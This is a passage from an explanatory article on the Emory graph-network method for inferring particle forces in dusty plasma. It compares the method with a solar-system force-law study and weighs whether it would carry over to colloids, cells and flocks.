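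That statement is too broad, because Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had already inferred a force law and a separate mass for each of 31 bodies in the solar system. Yu and colleagues cite this work elsewhere in their paper as an example of finding a formula within a large set of possibilities.

Lemos and colleagues trained a graph network on 30 years of positions, half an hour apart, for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network calculated a force for each of the 465 pairs and applied it in opposite directions to the two bodies. The program divided the total force on each body by a number that served as its mass. Training adjusted these numbers along with the network's weights, except for the Sun's number, which stayed at 1 to set the scale. The Emory team used the manufacturer's value of 1.65 nanograms for the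 same purpose.

The masses first fitted with the network had an average error of 9.1%. A second program then searched through more than 100 million formulas for a simple one that matched the network's forces, and found Newton's law of gravity. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with this formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also forecast the orbits better than the network, whose forecasts began to drift after several months.

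Lemos and colleagues' mass estimates were least accurate for bodies that barely affect others. Gravity accelerates light and heavy bodies equally, so a body's own orbit is little help in estimating its mass. Electric forces don't, which makes mass easier to infer in the dusty plasma. The plasma is harder to model in other respects, because drag and a trap act on every grain, and wakes break the rule, which Lemos and colleagues imposed, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other.

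Other graph networks also allow for differences between members of a system. *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (2024) reports recovering the hidden properties of members that behave differently. Hashemi and Izadkhah (2024), in *A Graph Neural Network Simulation of Dispersed Systems*, modelled spheres of mixed sizes sinking through a liquid, but their network takes each sphere's radius as a known input and simulates the motion. *Hierarchical equivariant graph neural networks for forecasting collective motion in vortex clusters and microswimmers* (2025) also aims to predict motion, which can be useful even without a separate, readable force for each pair.

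| Method | Needed beforehand | Can particles differ? | Can forces be unequal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset formula (Yu, Cho and Burton) | The formula and realistic simulated errors | If the formula allows it | If the formula allows it | Coefficients |
| Sparse regression (Howe and colleagues) | A library containing the right terms | Not tested | Not tested | A formula |
| Langevin inference (Brückner, Ronceray and Broedersz) | A set of functions and a description of the noise | Not in the existing method, according to Yu and colleagues | Nothing in the equation rules it out | Force curves and noise strength |
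| Graph network for identical particles (Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues) | That the particles are identical | No | Depends on the design | An average force |
| Graph network with learned masses (Lemos and colleagues) | Newton's second and third laws | Yes | No | Masses, forecasts and then a formula |
| Emory networks (Yu and colleagues) | What each force depends on, and a size identifier | Yes | Yes | Force curves |

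Of these methods, only the Emory one has been used to infer unequal forces between particles of different sizes from laboratory recordings. This claim is narrower than the paper's, but still substantial.

The solar-system study also suggests two improvements. The Emory team could give each grain an adjustable number, learned during training, instead of identifying it by average height. This would help in systems without a convenient identifier, but it might make training less reliable. Lemos and colleagues had to restart training whenever it got stuck at a poor solution. The team could also search for a formula that matches its learned curves. Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in their search, which suffice for gravity, but screening would also require exponentials.

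### What would another system have to offer?

Burton called the framework "universal" in Emory University's announcement, and said it could potentially be applied to other many-body systems. Yu and colleagues write that it suits physical and biological systems with "arbitrarily complex interactions". The general idea of giving each kind of force its own network may travel that far. The network they actually built requires five things:

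- The forces act in pairs, so that adding them up gives the right total.
- Something measurable distinguishes one particle from another.
- The tracking program can follow each particle without confusing it with its neighbours.
- The particles keep meeting in new arrangements and at different speeds.
- The effect of velocity has a known form, such as drag proportional to speed.

In its 2023 conference abstract, *Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning*, the team reported a failure involving the condition that forces be pairwise, but gave no details of the regimes in which the model failed. *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, the 2024 abstract by Yu and colleagues, does not mention the failure.

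How tightly the grains are packed matters more than how many there are, although Yu expects trouble in clouds of thousands of grains. The Emory plasma contains roughly 20,000 to 60,000 ions per cubic millimetre. Fifteen grains with 10,000 surplus electrons each, spread through the 100 cubic millimetres they move through, carry about 1,500 electrons per cubic millimetre, or 2.5 to 7.5% of the ions' charge. For 2,000 grains in the same space to carry 10,000 electrons each, they would need 3 to 10 times as much charge as all the ions carry. They could not keep that many, so every grain's charge would depend on the others. If the same 2,000 grains were spread over a hundred times the area, their charge would again be only about 3 to 10% of the ions'.

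Crowding can also matter locally. Howe and colleagues cite simulations in which a grain's charge and the shape of its ion wake depend on where its neighbours are. To account for this, Yu suggests a more elaborate graph network, which could first update each grain's hidden state, including its charge, according to its neighbours, and then use the updated states to calculate the forces. The result would be harder to interpret, because the force between two grains would no longer be a single curve for given heights and sizes.

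Even another dusty plasma may not meet all the conditions. In Plasmakristall-4, an experiment on the International Space Station, grains are nearly weightless, so heavy ones don't sink below light ones and average height would no longer indicate size. The experiment also repeatedly reverses its electric field, which creates wakes on both sides of each grain along the field. The interaction network would therefore need each pair's orientation relative to the field as an input, as well as the distance between the grains.

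### Colloids

The team hopes to use the method on colloids, among other systems. Colloids are small particles suspended in a liquid, as in paint and ink. Microscope images can show their positions and sometimes their sizes, and Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues have already used a graph network to study self-propelled colloids. However, the Emory equation of motion does not describe colloids correctly.

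By the standard formula for drag in a liquid, a sphere one micrometre across in water loses its speed in less than a tenth of a microsecond. An Emory grain takes about a second. An ordinary camera cannot record such a brief acceleration, so the model would have to predict velocity instead, as the force divided by the drag coefficient. The sphere's mass would not appear in that equation, so the team could not use its main check, which compares two estimates of mass. According to *Learning dynamical models from stochastic trajectories* (2024), efficient methods for inferring this simpler kind of motion already exist.

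Random kicks would also greatly lower the fit score. At 100 pictures a second, kicks from water molecules give the sphere an apparent speed of about 9 micrometres per second along each axis, while a steady force of 10 femtonewtons moves it at only about 1 micrometre per second. Even the exact force law would therefore have an R² of about 0.01. One could still measure the force by averaging over many thousands of steps, but a score of 0.99 would indicate an error.

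The assumption of pairwise forces is also doubtful in a crowded suspension. A moving sphere drags liquid along with it, which carries other spheres, and a third sphere changes the flow between the first two. The best candidates would be dilute suspensions, where the particles are usually far enough apart for these flows to be weak but still come close often enough for the method to learn their forces.

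### Cells and flocks

Cells differ from one another, so a model that distinguishes individuals could suit them. A cell's size could identify it until it grows or divides. But cells also propel themselves, and the direction a cell moves next may depend on its shape or internal chemistry, which a record of positions doesn't include. Two cells in the same place with the same neighbours may therefore move differently. The Emory networks would predict the average of the two motions and count deviations from it as error, whereas Langevin inference at least measures this variation as part of the motion.

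We also have no reason to expect a cell's own motion to follow a simple drag law. If a cell speeds up when slow and slows down when fast, a single drag coefficient cannot describe its motion. The model would need a network that takes velocity as an input, and the weak form would no longer remove every derivative of the data.

Flocks raise a further difficulty, because birds and fish may respond to their neighbours' velocities. Suppose each of $N$ animals tries to match the velocity of all the others, with strength $\kappa$. The total effect on animal $i$ is

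$$\sum_{j\ne i}\kappa(\vec v_j-\vec v_i)=\kappa N(\vec V-\vec v_i),$$

where $\vec V$ is the average velocity of the flock. If $\vec V$ stays constant, this is exactly the formula for drag in a steady current. The Emory model could fit it perfectly while reporting strong drag and no interaction at all. To tell the two apart, researchers would need recordings in which the flock turns or changes speed, or in which animals respond only to nearby neighbours and those neighbours keep changing. They would also have to add the relative velocity to the interaction network's inputs.

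Nemenman planned to teach students at the Konstanz School of Collective Behavior in Germany to use AI to infer the physics of collective motion in a living system, according to Emory University. This shows where he wants to apply the approach, but it is not yet a result.

### What has the team done with the method since?

The follow-up work still concerns dusty plasma. In *Using machine learning to turn particles into probes in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Nemenman and colleagues presented the grains as measuring instruments whose motion reveals the surrounding plasma's charge density and the structure of the wakes. This use suits the method well because it requires no new kind of motion or force.

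Yu also proposed switching the plasma on and off at regular intervals and giving all three networks the stage of the cycle as an extra input. This could show how quickly the grains gain and lose charge, which in theory should take about a millisecond. The pauses would have to be short, because a grain falls half a millimetre in the first hundredth of a second without the field. The current 0.08-second averaging window would blur most of a change that brief, so the experiment would probably need faster scanning and a shorter window.

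*DustNET* (Wang, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider effort to support machine learning in the field. Its 31 authors include Burton and Nemenman, as well as Lorin Matthews and Truell Hyde, who worked on the sparse-regression study with Howe, so the same people may eventually compare the two methods on shared data.

In July 2026, the US Department of Energy selected a project led by Burton and Nemenman for the first phase of its Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science. Burton said the team is now building on the dusty plasma study, according to Emory News' *Emory receives U.S. Genesis Mission award to speed discovery through AI* (2026). He wants a tool that can analyse plasmas ranging from 2,000 particles in a laboratory to shock waves from exploding stars. The team includes the astrophysicist Anatoly Spitkovsky of Princeton University and Ammar Hakim of the Princeton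 Plasma Physics Laboratory.

The award therefore builds on the earlier research, but the new tool will probably have to work differently. Two thousand particles have about four million directed pairs, 19,000 times as many as 15 grains. At the present program's speed, training on a recording of the same length would take a desktop computer roughly four to seven years. More computing power and a rule for ignoring distant pairs could make the training practical, but the present method also relies on tracking individual particles, which nobody can do in the remains of an exploded star.

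Nemenman says he wants to find an equivalent of the ideal gas law for more complex systems. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, so a similar law would be a different kind of result from the force curves in the 2025 study. The first-phase awards fund teams to design and demonstrate such approaches, and Emory News reports plans for the project but no findings.
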